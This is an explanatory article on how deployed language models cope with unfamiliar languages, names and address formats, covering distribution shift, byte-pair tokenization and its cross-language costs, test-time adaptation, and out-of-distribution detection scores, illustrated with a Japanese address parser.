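# How deployed AI systems adapt to unfamiliar languages, names and address formats

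## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and where a system can adapt

Machine-learning systems learn from training data, a collection of examples that developers assemble before release. After release, people send them messages in languages with little text online, surnames that no training example contained, and addresses from countries the developers never considered. Researchers study how far performance drops on such inputs and what part of the system can change in response.

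Addresses make a convenient example, because they are short and usually have a right answer that someone can check. An address parser is a program that splits an address into labeled parts, so that other software can sort mail or find a building on a map. Its schema is the fixed list of fields it must fill. Suppose a company trains a parser on North American and European addresses, with a schema of house number, street, city, region and postal code. A customer then types:

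東京都渋谷区渋谷2丁目21-1

The string begins with the largest unit, Tokyo (東京都), and narrows to Shibuya ward (渋谷区), a district also called Shibuya (渋谷), a numbered part of that district (2丁目, or 2-chōme), and finally block 21, building 1. It has no spaces between the parts and no street name, because most Japanese addresses don't use street names.

Addresses in Latin letters conventionally reverse the order, so the same place becomes 2-21-1 Shibuya, Shibuya-ku, Tokyo. This version looks much more like the training data, which makes a mistake harder to spot. The parser can label "Shibuya" as the street and "Shibuya-ku" as the city, and return a well-formed record even though the address has no street name.

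### New inputs, new answers and missing categories

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is written p_train(x, y) ≠ p_test(x, y), where x is an input and y is the correct output. The probability of a pair is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), where p(x) is how often the input occurs and p(y|x) is how likely y is to be the correct output for x.

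*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model does worse when its inputs differ from its training data. Training looks for the function f with the lowest average error on n examples, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss L measures how wrong an output is. As n grows, this average approaches the expected error in use, but only if the examples and the later inputs come from the same distribution. Ten million Western addresses therefore give an excellent estimate of an address parser's error on other Western addresses, but almost no information about its error on addresses in Tokyo.

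Covariate shift occurs when only p(x) changes and the rule that links inputs to outputs stays the same. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on photographs of dogs on grass that later sees a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the correct label is still "dog". Models fail here because they often learn features that merely accompany the right answer in the training data. "The first number is the house number" is one such shortcut. It works for nearly all American addresses, but a model that applied it to the Tokyo address would mistake the 2, which belongs to the chōme, for the house number.

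In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before 2023 that is asked which team Lionel Messi plays for and may still favor Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. Addresses can also go out of date. South Korea introduced street-based addresses in 2011 and retired its older system, based on plots of land, at the end of 2013. A program that sorts Korean addresses into current and obsolete should then have changed its answer for the same plot-based address, but reading the unchanged string more carefully would not have helped it do so.

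The remaining case is an input that needs a category the system lacks. In Tamang and colleagues' example, a classifier with only the labels "dog" and "cat" receives a picture of a fox, so both available answers are wrong. The chōme in the Tokyo address poses the same problem because the company's schema has no field for it. Tamang and colleagues classify new categories as changes in p(y|x), which is formally valid because outputs that had zero probability in training now have some. The distinction still matters in practice, because better evidence can lead a system to the right output only if that output is among its options. Otherwise, someone has to extend the schema, or the system has to abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the input to a person or a fallback system.

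The Tokyo address has a script and an order that are new to the system, and it also needs a category the system lacks. It is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one that is very unlikely under the training distribution or falls outside the categories the developers built the system for. OOD describes a single input, while distribution shift describes a change in the data as a whole. One Tokyo address among a million American ones is OOD, even though it barely changes the overall distribution.

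### Why the label is hard to apply to a language model

The company can search its parser's training file and confirm that it contains no Japanese addresses. That check is rarely possible for a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. These models learn to predict text from enormous collections of web pages, books and other writing, and outsiders mostly cannot see what the collections contain.

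*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness, and their average score was about 41. Thirty-four of the indicators cover the resources used to build a model, including the mix of languages in its data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each met at most three of those 34. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The companies' secrecy is partly a choice, since IBM scored 95 overall.

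European Union law now requires a public summary of training data. The research group AIAL looked for these summaries in August 2026 and found that no provider named the specific websites it had crawled (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Most providers cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so a reader cannot check whether the version used included a particular Japanese business directory. Later that month, the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

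Researchers can try to infer the contents of a model's training data from its behavior, usually by measuring how well it predicts a text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) explains that this is difficult because natural language is repetitive, so a model may predict a text easily without having trained on it. Addresses are probably a bad case for this method, since a model that has trained on thousands of addresses beginning 東京都渋谷区 can predict most of a new one.

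Data from after the training cutoff is not necessarily unfamiliar either. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), a study of forecasting models, found that familiarity with a domain was still associated with better results on later data from that domain. The effect was small (a rank-biserial correlation of −0.13) and the evidence came from a single training collection, so the result is a reason for caution more than a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

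A stricter approach is to invent inputs that are unlikely to be in any system's training data. Image models had reached very high scores on older tests of distorted pictures, but nobody could tell whether they generalized better or had trained on the same distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six new distortions. These were hard for current models, but the best models still matched or beat the best human observers, which shows that a system can handle some inputs that are far from its training data.

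A familiar input can also come with an unfamiliar task. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that a model can look robust because a test resembles its training data, and then fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. A large language model has very likely trained on many Tokyo addresses, but fitting one into the company's five Western fields may be new to it.

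For these reasons, unfamiliarity is better treated as a matter of degree. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) controls the degree by training a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typos, then misspelling a chosen percentage of the words in the model's inputs. Rare words also vary in how unfamiliar they are. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), models trained on 100 million words handled the rarest words better than models trained on 10 million, even when those words had occurred equally often in both collections. Familiarity therefore depends on how much the model has learned about the surrounding language as well as on how often it has seen the word.

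Japanese address formats also range from common to rare. The Tokyo address follows the usual national pattern. Many people in Kyoto instead name two streets and a direction. Kyoto Tower, for example, is on Karasuma street, south of Shichijō street. In the city of Nanao, some addresses have a phonetic character in place of a block number. A model trained on plenty of Japanese text could find the Tokyo format routine and the Nanao format quite strange.

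### How an input passes through a language model

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are the words, parts of words or single bytes that the model reads and writes. The tokenizer can use only the tokens in the base vocabulary, a list that the developers fix before release, so it tends to split an unfamiliar name into more tokens than a common one.

The model looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that represents the token in the model's calculations. Training sets these numbers, and tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to end up with similar vectors. The model also receives information about the order of the tokens.

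The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a step called self-attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. In the Tokyo address, attention lets the vector for the second 渋谷 reflect that it comes after 渋谷区, so the model can treat it as the district rather than a repeat of the ward.

After the last layer, the model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). These probabilities sum to 1 for any input, even gibberish. The model selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it has written the address fields. Unfamiliar text does not stop this procedure, so an operator who wants a warning has to add a novelty detector, which scores how unfamiliar an input is and flags scores past a threshold.

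The weights, the numbers in the embeddings and layers learned during training, normally stay the same throughout. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on language-model agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with software tools), attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates. If a customer corrects the parser on Monday, the correction has no effect on Tuesday unless some part of the system stores it.

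### Where adaptation can happen

A parser built around a language model has several parts that can change after release.

| Place | What could change for the Tokyo address | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The operator adds instructions or a few correctly parsed Japanese addresses | Until the request or session ends |
| Token vocabulary | The system merges a recurring sequence such as 渋谷区 into one temporary token | Usually while it processes the current text |
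| Parser's rules | A developer or a model adds a large-to-small order and a chōme field | Until someone edits the rules |
| Stored notes | The system saves a customer's correction and retrieves it for similar addresses | Across sessions, until someone deletes or revises it |
| Weights | Further training on Japanese addresses adjusts the model's numbers | Until a reset or a later update |

A system can adapt through in-context learning, which means doing a new task from instructions, examples or reference material in the prompt, with its weights unchanged. The adaptation is immediate but lasts only while that material is in the prompt, and its success depends on the examples. Yang and colleagues cite tests on models that take both images and text, in which in-context learning was vulnerable when the examples came from a different domain than the test input. Similarly, three parsed Tokyo addresses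 in a prompt may not help a system much in parsing a Kyoto address.

Stored notes also reach the model through the prompt, but they remain after the session ends. People can inspect and edit them and move them to another system, an advantage that *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) stresses. But as a store grows, an old note can rank so low in the search results that the system never retrieves it, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) calls functional forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a related problem, in which outdated documents come to dominate the results.

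A rule could tell the parser to read from the largest unit to the smallest whenever an address opens with a Japanese prefecture. The parser could then reuse that rule without any training. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a model with fixed weights revises a robot's program after an error and later attempts can reuse the saved program.

A change to the weights requires no search and takes up no room in the prompt, and it may carry over to addresses unlike the ones that led to it. However, it gives engineers less control. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, once training has spread an experience across the weights, engineers find it hard to locate or delete, and repeated updates can damage earlier knowledge.

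However, weight changes can be temporary. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) separates episodic methods, which restore the original state after an input or task, from continual ones, which carry changes forward. Some episodic methods retrain part of a model for one input and then undo the update. A system's adaptation state is whatever it carries forward from earlier inputs that changes how it treats later ones.

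*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared adapting through the prompt with adapting through the weights. It tested a nine-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. Without adaptation, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its earlier attempts in the prompt raised that to 49.4% under the best policy, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning (training on success and failure) raised it to 51.6%. With past attempts in the prompt, the agent looked fewer things up, but it also often skipped inspecting the current task. The weight updates helped it resume inspecting tasks. This side effect seems more likely to carry over to addresses and rare languages than the sizes of the gains, which may not transfer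 because the tasks did not involve either.

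## How a fixed vocabulary breaks up unfamiliar text

Before a language model can parse an address, its tokenizer has to split the address into tokens from the base vocabulary. Most developers build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), originally a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for machine translation. Translation systems at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not produce any other word, which was a particular problem for names.

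### How byte-pair encoding works

In the version by Sennrich and colleagues, every word starts as a string of single characters. A program counts each pair of neighboring symbols in a collection of text and merges the most common pair into a new token. It repeats this as many times as the developers choose.

Their example is a tiny collection in which "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. Leaving out the symbol that marks the end of a word, the first four merges are:

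| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The first count is 9 because "newest" (6) and "widest" (3) both contain "es". The pair "st" also scores 9, and the program breaks the tie by taking the pair it found first. The pair "we" starts third with 8 but drops to 2 after the first merge, because the second "e" in "newest" now belongs to "es".

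Stopping here gives a vocabulary of 14 tokens, ten from single letters and four from merges. The developers then freeze the merge list, and the tokenizer applies the merges in the same order to all later text. The word "lowest" is new to this tokenizer but splits sensibly into "low" and "est". The surname "lowenstein" becomes "low", "e", "n", "s", "t", "e", "i", "n". Most of it stays as single letters, and the one larger piece is misleading because the name is unrelated to the word "low".

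Real vocabularies often have between 100,000 and 260,000 tokens, but they still cover names unevenly. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) checked a large list of first names against 12 tokenizers and found 23,095 that were a single token in at least one tokenizer, but only 4,052 that were in all 12. Common and short names were the most likely to be single tokens. Among names of equal frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black Americans as for white-associated names, and 1.55 times as high for names associated with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders.

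### Bytes in place of unknown characters

The toy tokenizer could not represent "shibuya" because its four training words contain no h, b, u, y or a. Older tokenizers replaced such a word with a single "unknown" token, so the model's input did not show which name the customer had typed.

Byte fallback solves this problem. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and most Japanese characters take three. *Training and Evaluation of a Multilingual Tokenizer for GPT-SW3* (2023) explains that byte fallback adds all 256 byte values to the vocabulary, so the tokenizer can write any character it lacks as bytes. If it has no token for 渋, the first character of Shibuya, it writes the three bytes E6, B8 and 8B (in hexadecimal).

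In other tokenizers, called byte-level, BPE starts from bytes and can merge them freely. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) points out that a token in such a vocabulary can end partway through a character. With either design, the tokenizer can encode any string.

The model may still be unable to interpret the string. The byte E6 begins 4,096 different characters, so its embedding carries very little information about 渋. The model has to combine three bytes to identify the character, and several characters to identify the place. If 渋谷 had its own token, training would already have given it an embedding that reflected how people use the name.

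Byte fallback can also hide a gap in the vocabulary. Pramod (2026), in *Efficiency Measured in English*, examined TinyLlama, a small model whose vocabulary contains none of the characters of Odia, an Indian script. Raw bytes made up 93.6% of the tokens for Odia text, yet the rate of unknown tokens, which engineers often monitor, was zero. With an older model, mBERT, 87.9% of the tokens for Odia text were the unknown token, which made the model seem very efficient at 1.10 tokens per word. Bytes at least preserve the information that the unknown token discards. Pramod measured only the tokenizers, so her results don't show how much accuracy the models lost.

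Writing an unfamiliar character is also harder than reading one, because the model has to produce its bytes in the right order. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) trained a small model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its text prediction leveled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, but its ability to produce valid characters took 4.2 billion to level off. A parser that copies a rare place name into a field could therefore output bytes that software can't decode, although this should be less of a problem for a large, fully trained model.

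### What extra tokens cost

Researchers call the average number of tokens per word a tokenizer's fertility. This measure doesn't suit Japanese, which has no spaces between words. A better comparison uses translations of the same text and divides one token count by the other:

P = tokens in the language / tokens in English

Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, calculated this ratio for 31 languages, using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Câmara founded a company that develops language models, but anyone can repeat the count with public tools. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, also used translated text but divided tokens per word in each language by tokens per word in English. The results below are for o200k_base, the OpenAI tokenizer used by GPT-4o and GPT-5.

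| Language | Total tokens relative to English (Câmara) | Tokens per word relative to English (Somide) |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 6.76 | 7.36 |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 1.85 |
| Hausa | 2.15 | 1.35 |
| Japanese | 1.91 | not measured |
| Zulu | 1.62 | 2.26 |
| Swahili | 1.42 | 1.54 |

The two measures disagree sharply on Yoruba and Zulu, and total tokens are the better guide to what a message will cost. The texts differ, but the main reason for the disagreement is probably word length. Zulu expresses in one word what takes several in English, so a high count per word overstates the cost of a message. Yoruba uses many short words, so its count per word understates the cost.

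Languages written in the Latin alphabet can also need many tokens, as Yoruba does. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, compared translated programming lessons in six languages and found that Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many o200k_base tokens as English, more than Bengali (1.56) or Tamil (2.09). They suggest that the vocabulary covers Yoruba's accents and underdots poorly. Long-vowel marks in romanized Japanese addresses, as in Shijō, could raise the token count in the same way.

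Providers usually charge per token, so a message that needs seven times as many tokens costs about seven times as much. At the prices he used, Somide estimated that a service with a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words in and 1,000 words out, would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. Models generate one token at a time, so an Amharic answer would also take about seven times as long at the same number of tokens per second. A 128,000-token context window (the maximum amount of text a model can process at once) holds about 105,000 English words but only about 14,000 Amharic ones.

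The extra cost for a single Tokyo address is a tiny fraction of a cent. The context limit matters more if the company wants to put hundreds of parsed Japanese addresses, or a long guide to Japanese address formats, in the prompt.

A high token count doesn't necessarily mean poor answers, although it may still be a useful warning sign. Somide compared the ratios for 15 African languages with GPT-4o's scores on three tests and found almost no correlation (r = 0.04). Amharic had by far the highest ratio but averaged 59% on the tests, while Wolof had a ratio of only 1.52 and averaged 37%. Fifteen languages are too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, the most likely explanation is that the amount of text a model trained on in a language matters much more than how compactly its tokenizer splits that language.

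*Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about names. Three models had trouble matching names written in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. One model's tokenizer used about 16 tokens per Marathi name and the others used 9 or 10, but the gap in matching performance between Devanagari and Latin script was similar for all three. Automatically converting names to Latin letters reduced the number of tokens but didn't reliably improve matching. People's usual Latin spellings did improve it, presumably because they appeared in the models' training data.

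### How a model reassembles the pieces

A model's layers can often put the pieces of a split word back together, which limits the damage from splitting it. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that have their own token in Llama 2 7B, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They tracked the vector of the last piece through the model's 32 layers and checked which token's embedding it most resembled. Around layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80% of the time. When the researchers introduced typos instead, the closest embedding was that of the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

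Words without their own token have no embedding to compare against. To test these words, Kaplan and colleagues copied the vector of each word's last piece into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the correct word 64% of the time. For about 23% of words, no layer's vector produced the correct word. The model may still have been able to use those words by drawing on the vectors of their other pieces, but it had apparently not combined the pieces into one vector. The test words came from English Wikipedia, and the failure rate is probably higher for names the model has rarely seen.

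In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) identified the steps in reassembly by transplanting internal values from a run where it succeeded into one where it failed. In Llama 2 7B, most of the reassembly happens in the second layer. Self-attention first carries information about the earlier piece to the last piece. A feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately, then combines that information with the last piece's own vector. Transplanting only the attention output closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs. They found the same two steps in all 12 models they tested, although some models spread them over more layers.

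Whether a model reassembles a split word depends on where the split falls. Llama 2 handled "ad" + "vanced" almost exactly like the whole word "advanced". After "advance" + "d", it predicted endings such as "raft" and "iet", as if the d had started a new word ("draft" or "diet"). Busigin and Pinter's method compares a split word with the same word as a single token, so they could study only English words that exist in both forms. Their results don't show whether models reassemble rare names in the same way.

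Models can also cope with splits they never saw in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, split the text of 20 English tests at random. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1%. Some unusual splits improved results. Llama normally groups the digits of a long number from the left, and grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised its accuracy on 10-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

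This robustness appears during instruction tuning, the training stage where a model learns to answer requests. Before that stage, models treated unusual splits as spelling mistakes and imitated them, producing words like "haviin". A parser built on a model without instruction tuning will therefore probably have more trouble with unusual splits.

Random splits reduce performance more in other languages than in English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran a similar experiment in 27 languages and found average drops of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3 8B and 10% for Gemma 3 12B. The drops were larger in languages that already needed more tokens per word. The main results exclude nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Nepali, partly because Qwen's tokenizer already splits them almost character by character,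 so few other splits are possible. Further training on varied splits reduced the losses, and doing this with English text alone also helped in other languages.

### Tokens with almost no training

A string with its own token can also cause trouble. Training adjusts a token's embedding mainly when that token occurs in the text, so a token that almost never occurs keeps an embedding close to its random starting values. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these under-trained tokens, also known as glitch tokens. They can cause a model to make things up or produce garbled text. The title refers to SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that had its own token in GPT-3's vocabulary. When users asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat it, the model answered "distribute".

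A vocabulary can contain tokens the model has rarely or never trained on because developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller collection of text than they use to train the model. A username can be common in the first collection and almost absent from the second. BPE also creates intermediate pieces that later merges can remove from the text. Sennrich and colleagues found that their merges had created "safeguar", which then disappeared from the training text because every instance had merged into "safeguard". If such a piece stays in the vocabulary, a customer who leaves off the final d could trigger a token the model has never trained on.

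The problem is widespread. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) analyzed 7,895 of these tokens from ten models. Developers can search for and remove them before release. For models whose weights are already fixed, *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text differently.

### Repairs before release

Developers can improve a vocabulary before release in several ways, but each requires guessing what people will later type. Hypertokens and byte-grouping models don't require this guess because they form larger units during use.

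The most direct fix is a larger vocabulary, but it helps only the scripts that developers include in it. Meta expanded its vocabulary from 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 to about 200,000 in Llama 4 and trained on more languages. According to Somide, this cut the number of tokens per word for languages in the Ethiopic script from 9.26 to 3.24. Google's Gemma 4, with a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, had a ratio of 2.65. Neither model did much for N'Ko, a West African script that still needed almost nine times as many tokens per word as English.

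Adding tokens to the vocabulary also makes the model bigger. Each token in a model the size of Llama 2 7B has an embedding of 4,096 numbers, so 100,000 more tokens add about 410 million numbers, or twice that if the output layer stores its own set. Added tokens that rarely appear in the training text may also be under-trained.

Adding tokens to the vocabulary sometimes has no effect, because most tokenizers first cut text into chunks with a fixed rule and never merge across the cuts. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) describes a common rule that cuts Nepali words at their vowel signs, so a token for the whole word can never form. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project for 1,600 languages, had the same problem and had to change the rule as well as the vocabulary.

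*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) argues that the best time to choose tokens is before training begins. For existing models, *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own reassembly process to choose new tokens and their starting embeddings. This reduced token counts without hurting performance relative to an earlier method, particularly for less common languages in non-Latin scripts. Names that aren't added to the vocabulary are still split as before.

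Another approach changes which pairs BPE merges. Ordinary BPE merges the most common pair overall, which usually favors the languages with the most text. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) instead starts each merge by finding the language that currently needs the most tokens for the same content. It counts pairs only in that language, merges the most common one, and applies the merge to every language.

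With 30 languages and 128,000 tokens, this reduced the Gini coefficient of token counts from 0.064 to 0.007. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and 0 means that every language needs the same number of tokens. Overall compression barely changed. The starting value was already low, so the 89% reduction is a small absolute change. The researchers also trained models with a hybrid version, which uses ordinary BPE for the first half of the merges. Accuracy rose slightly in 14 of 22 languages and fell slightly in 6, mostly within the margin of error. Many of the scores were close to random guessing, so these tests could easily have missed a real difference.

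Parity-aware BPE needs a list of languages and sample text in each. A language missing from the list gets no merges of its own. Equalizing token counts between languages also doesn't help much with rare strings within a language. Japanese text could average no more tokens than the same content in English, while the characters of an obscure village name still split into bytes.

A company with a narrow task can tailor the vocabulary to it. *AdaptiVocab* (Nakash, Calderon et al., 2025) replaced 10,000 of the 32,768 tokens in Mistral 7B with new tokens for sequences common in one subject, such as earth science. A new token can span several words, which accounts for much of the reduction in token count. Its embedding is a weighted average of the embeddings of its pieces, e_new = Σ wᵢeᵢ, where i is a piece's position. For input embeddings, the weights grow with exp(2i), so the last piece counts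 most, because the next word follows it. For output embeddings, the weights shrink at the same rate, so the first piece counts most.

Swapping the model's vocabulary reduced the number of input tokens by 23% to 28%. Without further training, the swap also lowered an AI judge's average rating of the model's earth-science writing from 3.15 to 1.90 out of 5. Four hours of training on one graphics card brought the rating back to 3.16. In games and toys, the domain with the least training text, the adapted model scored 2.69, compared with 2.97 for a model that had the same training but kept its old vocabulary.

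To make room, the method discards the tokens least common in the chosen subject, and Nakash and colleagues note that many of these are words in other languages. If the address company tailored its vocabulary to its Western addresses, it would probably lose many of its Japanese tokens. The tokenizer could still encode the first Tokyo address, but would probably need more tokens than before.

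## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

An address-parsing model fills in its fields for any address, however strange, so a company that deploys one needs a novelty detector to flag unfamiliar addresses. These detectors differ mainly in the score they use to measure unfamiliarity.

### Four common scores

The simplest score is the probability of the model's top answer, maxᵢ pᵢ. Suppose one part of the parser decides whether an address follows the American or the German layout. A 50–50 split suggests that something is wrong, and 98% for one layout suggests a familiar address. But the probabilities have to sum to 1 over the available answers, so the Tokyo address, which follows neither layout, can still get 98% for one of them if the other fits even worse.

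Energy uses the raw scores zᵢ, before the model converts them to probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

An input with raw scores of 12 and 8 gets a top probability of 98.2%, and so does an input with raw scores of 4 and 0, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. The inputs' energies are about −12 and −4, respectively. Familiar inputs tend to produce at least one high raw score, and therefore low energy, so a detector based on energy could accept the first input and flag the second.

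The Mahalanobis distance ignores the model's answer and looks at its internal vectors. The detector averages the vectors of an input's tokens into a single vector h and computes:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of these vectors over the training data, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. Dividing by Σ scales each deviation by the normal variation in its direction. For example, if the training vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to d² along the first axis and 25 along the second.

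The fourth score is the average log-probability per token, where L is the number of tokens:

(1/L) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The average log-probability per token is high when the model could predict each token from the ones before it. A detector can compute this average for the input or for the model's output. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the negative of this average.

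### Why a likely text can still be unfamiliar

Averaging over tokens can make a rare name look ordinary. Suppose a model gives a place name a probability of one in a million. If the name is a single token, its log-probability is −13.8. If the tokenizer splits it into three tokens with the same combined probability, the average is only −4.6 per token. Tokenizers tend to split rare names more than common ones, so averaging mostly understates the rarity of the names that the detector should flag. A common opening such as 東京都渋谷区 can also raise the average enough to hide a strange ending.

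The probabilities a model assigns to its output can also be a misleading sign of whether an input is familiar. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested a summarization model trained on BBC articles. They paired BBC articles with articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and compared the average log-probabilities of the summaries. The BBC article's summary had the higher average in only 42% of pairs, worse than guessing. Earlier researchers had noticed that models of this kind often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A model can give a stock sentence like that a high probability even when it has failed to summarize the article.

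Hofmann and colleagues add that an article has many good summaries, so each one gets a fairly low probability even when the article is familiar. A sentence has fewer good translations, and in their translation tests the average log-probability did about as well as most other scores. An address usually has only one correct parse, so this average may be more useful for address parsers than for summarizers.

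### Distant and nearly familiar text

The Mahalanobis distance also loses information by averaging each text's tokens. In an example by Hofmann and colleagues, every familiar text has one token near the point (1, 1) and another near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). All of these texts average to about (0, 0), so the distance can't separate familiar texts from unfamiliar ones. AP-OOD instead learns a set of directions. For each direction, it averages the tokens, giving more weight to those pointing that way, and compares the result with the same kind of average over the training data. It then adds up the squared differences.

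The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar texts that each detector missed, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts. Researchers call this measure FPR95. Random guessing would miss 95%.

| Model's training data | Unfamiliar texts | Average log-probability of output | Mahalanobis distance of input | AP-OOD on input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles (summarization) | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 77.8 | 92.2 | 12.9 |
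| BBC articles (summarization) | Reddit posts | 48.3 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| BBC articles (summarization) | Casual dialogues | 47.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| WMT15 (English–French translation) | IT texts | 44.9 | 37.8 | 21.9 |
| WMT15 (English–French translation) | Legal texts | 90.8 | 90.8 | 89.2 |
| WMT15 (English–French translation) | 2014 news test | 96.7 | 98.6 | 95.1 |

Across four summarization tests, AP-OOD missed an average of 4.7% of unfamiliar texts, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier detector. In translation, its best version missed 70.4%, only slightly better than the 77.1% for average log-probability. Because the same method performed so differently on the two tasks, a company can't assume that a good published result will carry over to addresses.

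The Mahalanobis distance easily separated Reddit posts from BBC articles but missed most articles from other news outlets. Researchers call inputs like the Reddit posts far out-of-distribution (far-OOD) and inputs like the other outlets' articles near-OOD. For the address parser, Japanese script is probably far from the training data, while the romanized address, 2-21-1 Shibuya, Shibuya-ku, Tokyo, is much nearer.

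Some scores fail to flag even inputs that are very different from the training data. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model to label online comments as toxic or not toxic. With the usual 95% threshold, the highest class probability missed every math problem and programming task in the test. This makes some sense, because a math problem clearly isn't toxic and the model had only two labels. The energy score missed 96% of the math problems and 81% of the programming tasks.

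Abbas and colleagues then trained a model with a third label for inputs outside the task, using examples of unfamiliar text written by a larger language model. The new model caught all the math and programming inputs. They repeated the experiment with a model that checked chatbot responses for one category of harm, using other categories from the same dataset as the nearly familiar inputs. Energy missed about 93% of these in both tests. The version trained on synthetic examples missed 56% in the first test and 66% in the second, and its accuracy on the original task fell from 84% to 69% in the first. Training on real examples of the unfamiliar categories still left 22% and 51% undetected, so a shortage of examples is only part of the problem.

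Image classifiers have similar trouble with images that closely resemble a known category but don't belong to it, and can accept them with high confidence. To reject such images, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, check whether an image has enough evidence for the particular category the classifier chose, instead of applying one confidence threshold to all categories. An address parser could similarly require specific evidence that "Shibuya" is a street, in addition to a high overall score, before labelling it as one.

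### Script and token counts

A program can check an input's script without running a model, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, records which script each character belongs to. If the company has only ever received addresses in Latin letters, this check will catch the original Tokyo address with almost no false alarms. It can't show that the address is Japanese, because the address is written entirely in Chinese characters that Japanese also uses. It also won't catch the romanized version, which is in Latin letters.

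Counting the tokens per word takes almost as little computation. With the toy tokenizer from the previous section, a limit of four would flag the surname "lowenstein" (eight tokens) but not "lowest" (two). For Japanese, tokens per character would be a better measure.

Token counts can miss unfamiliar text, however. The count stays low when a tokenizer replaces words with the unknown token, as mBERT's does with Odia, so a detector should also count unknown tokens and raw bytes. A high count can also be a false alarm, because a model may have learned a good deal about text that its vocabulary covers badly, as GPT-4o has with Amharic.

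### Languages that an identifier doesn't cover

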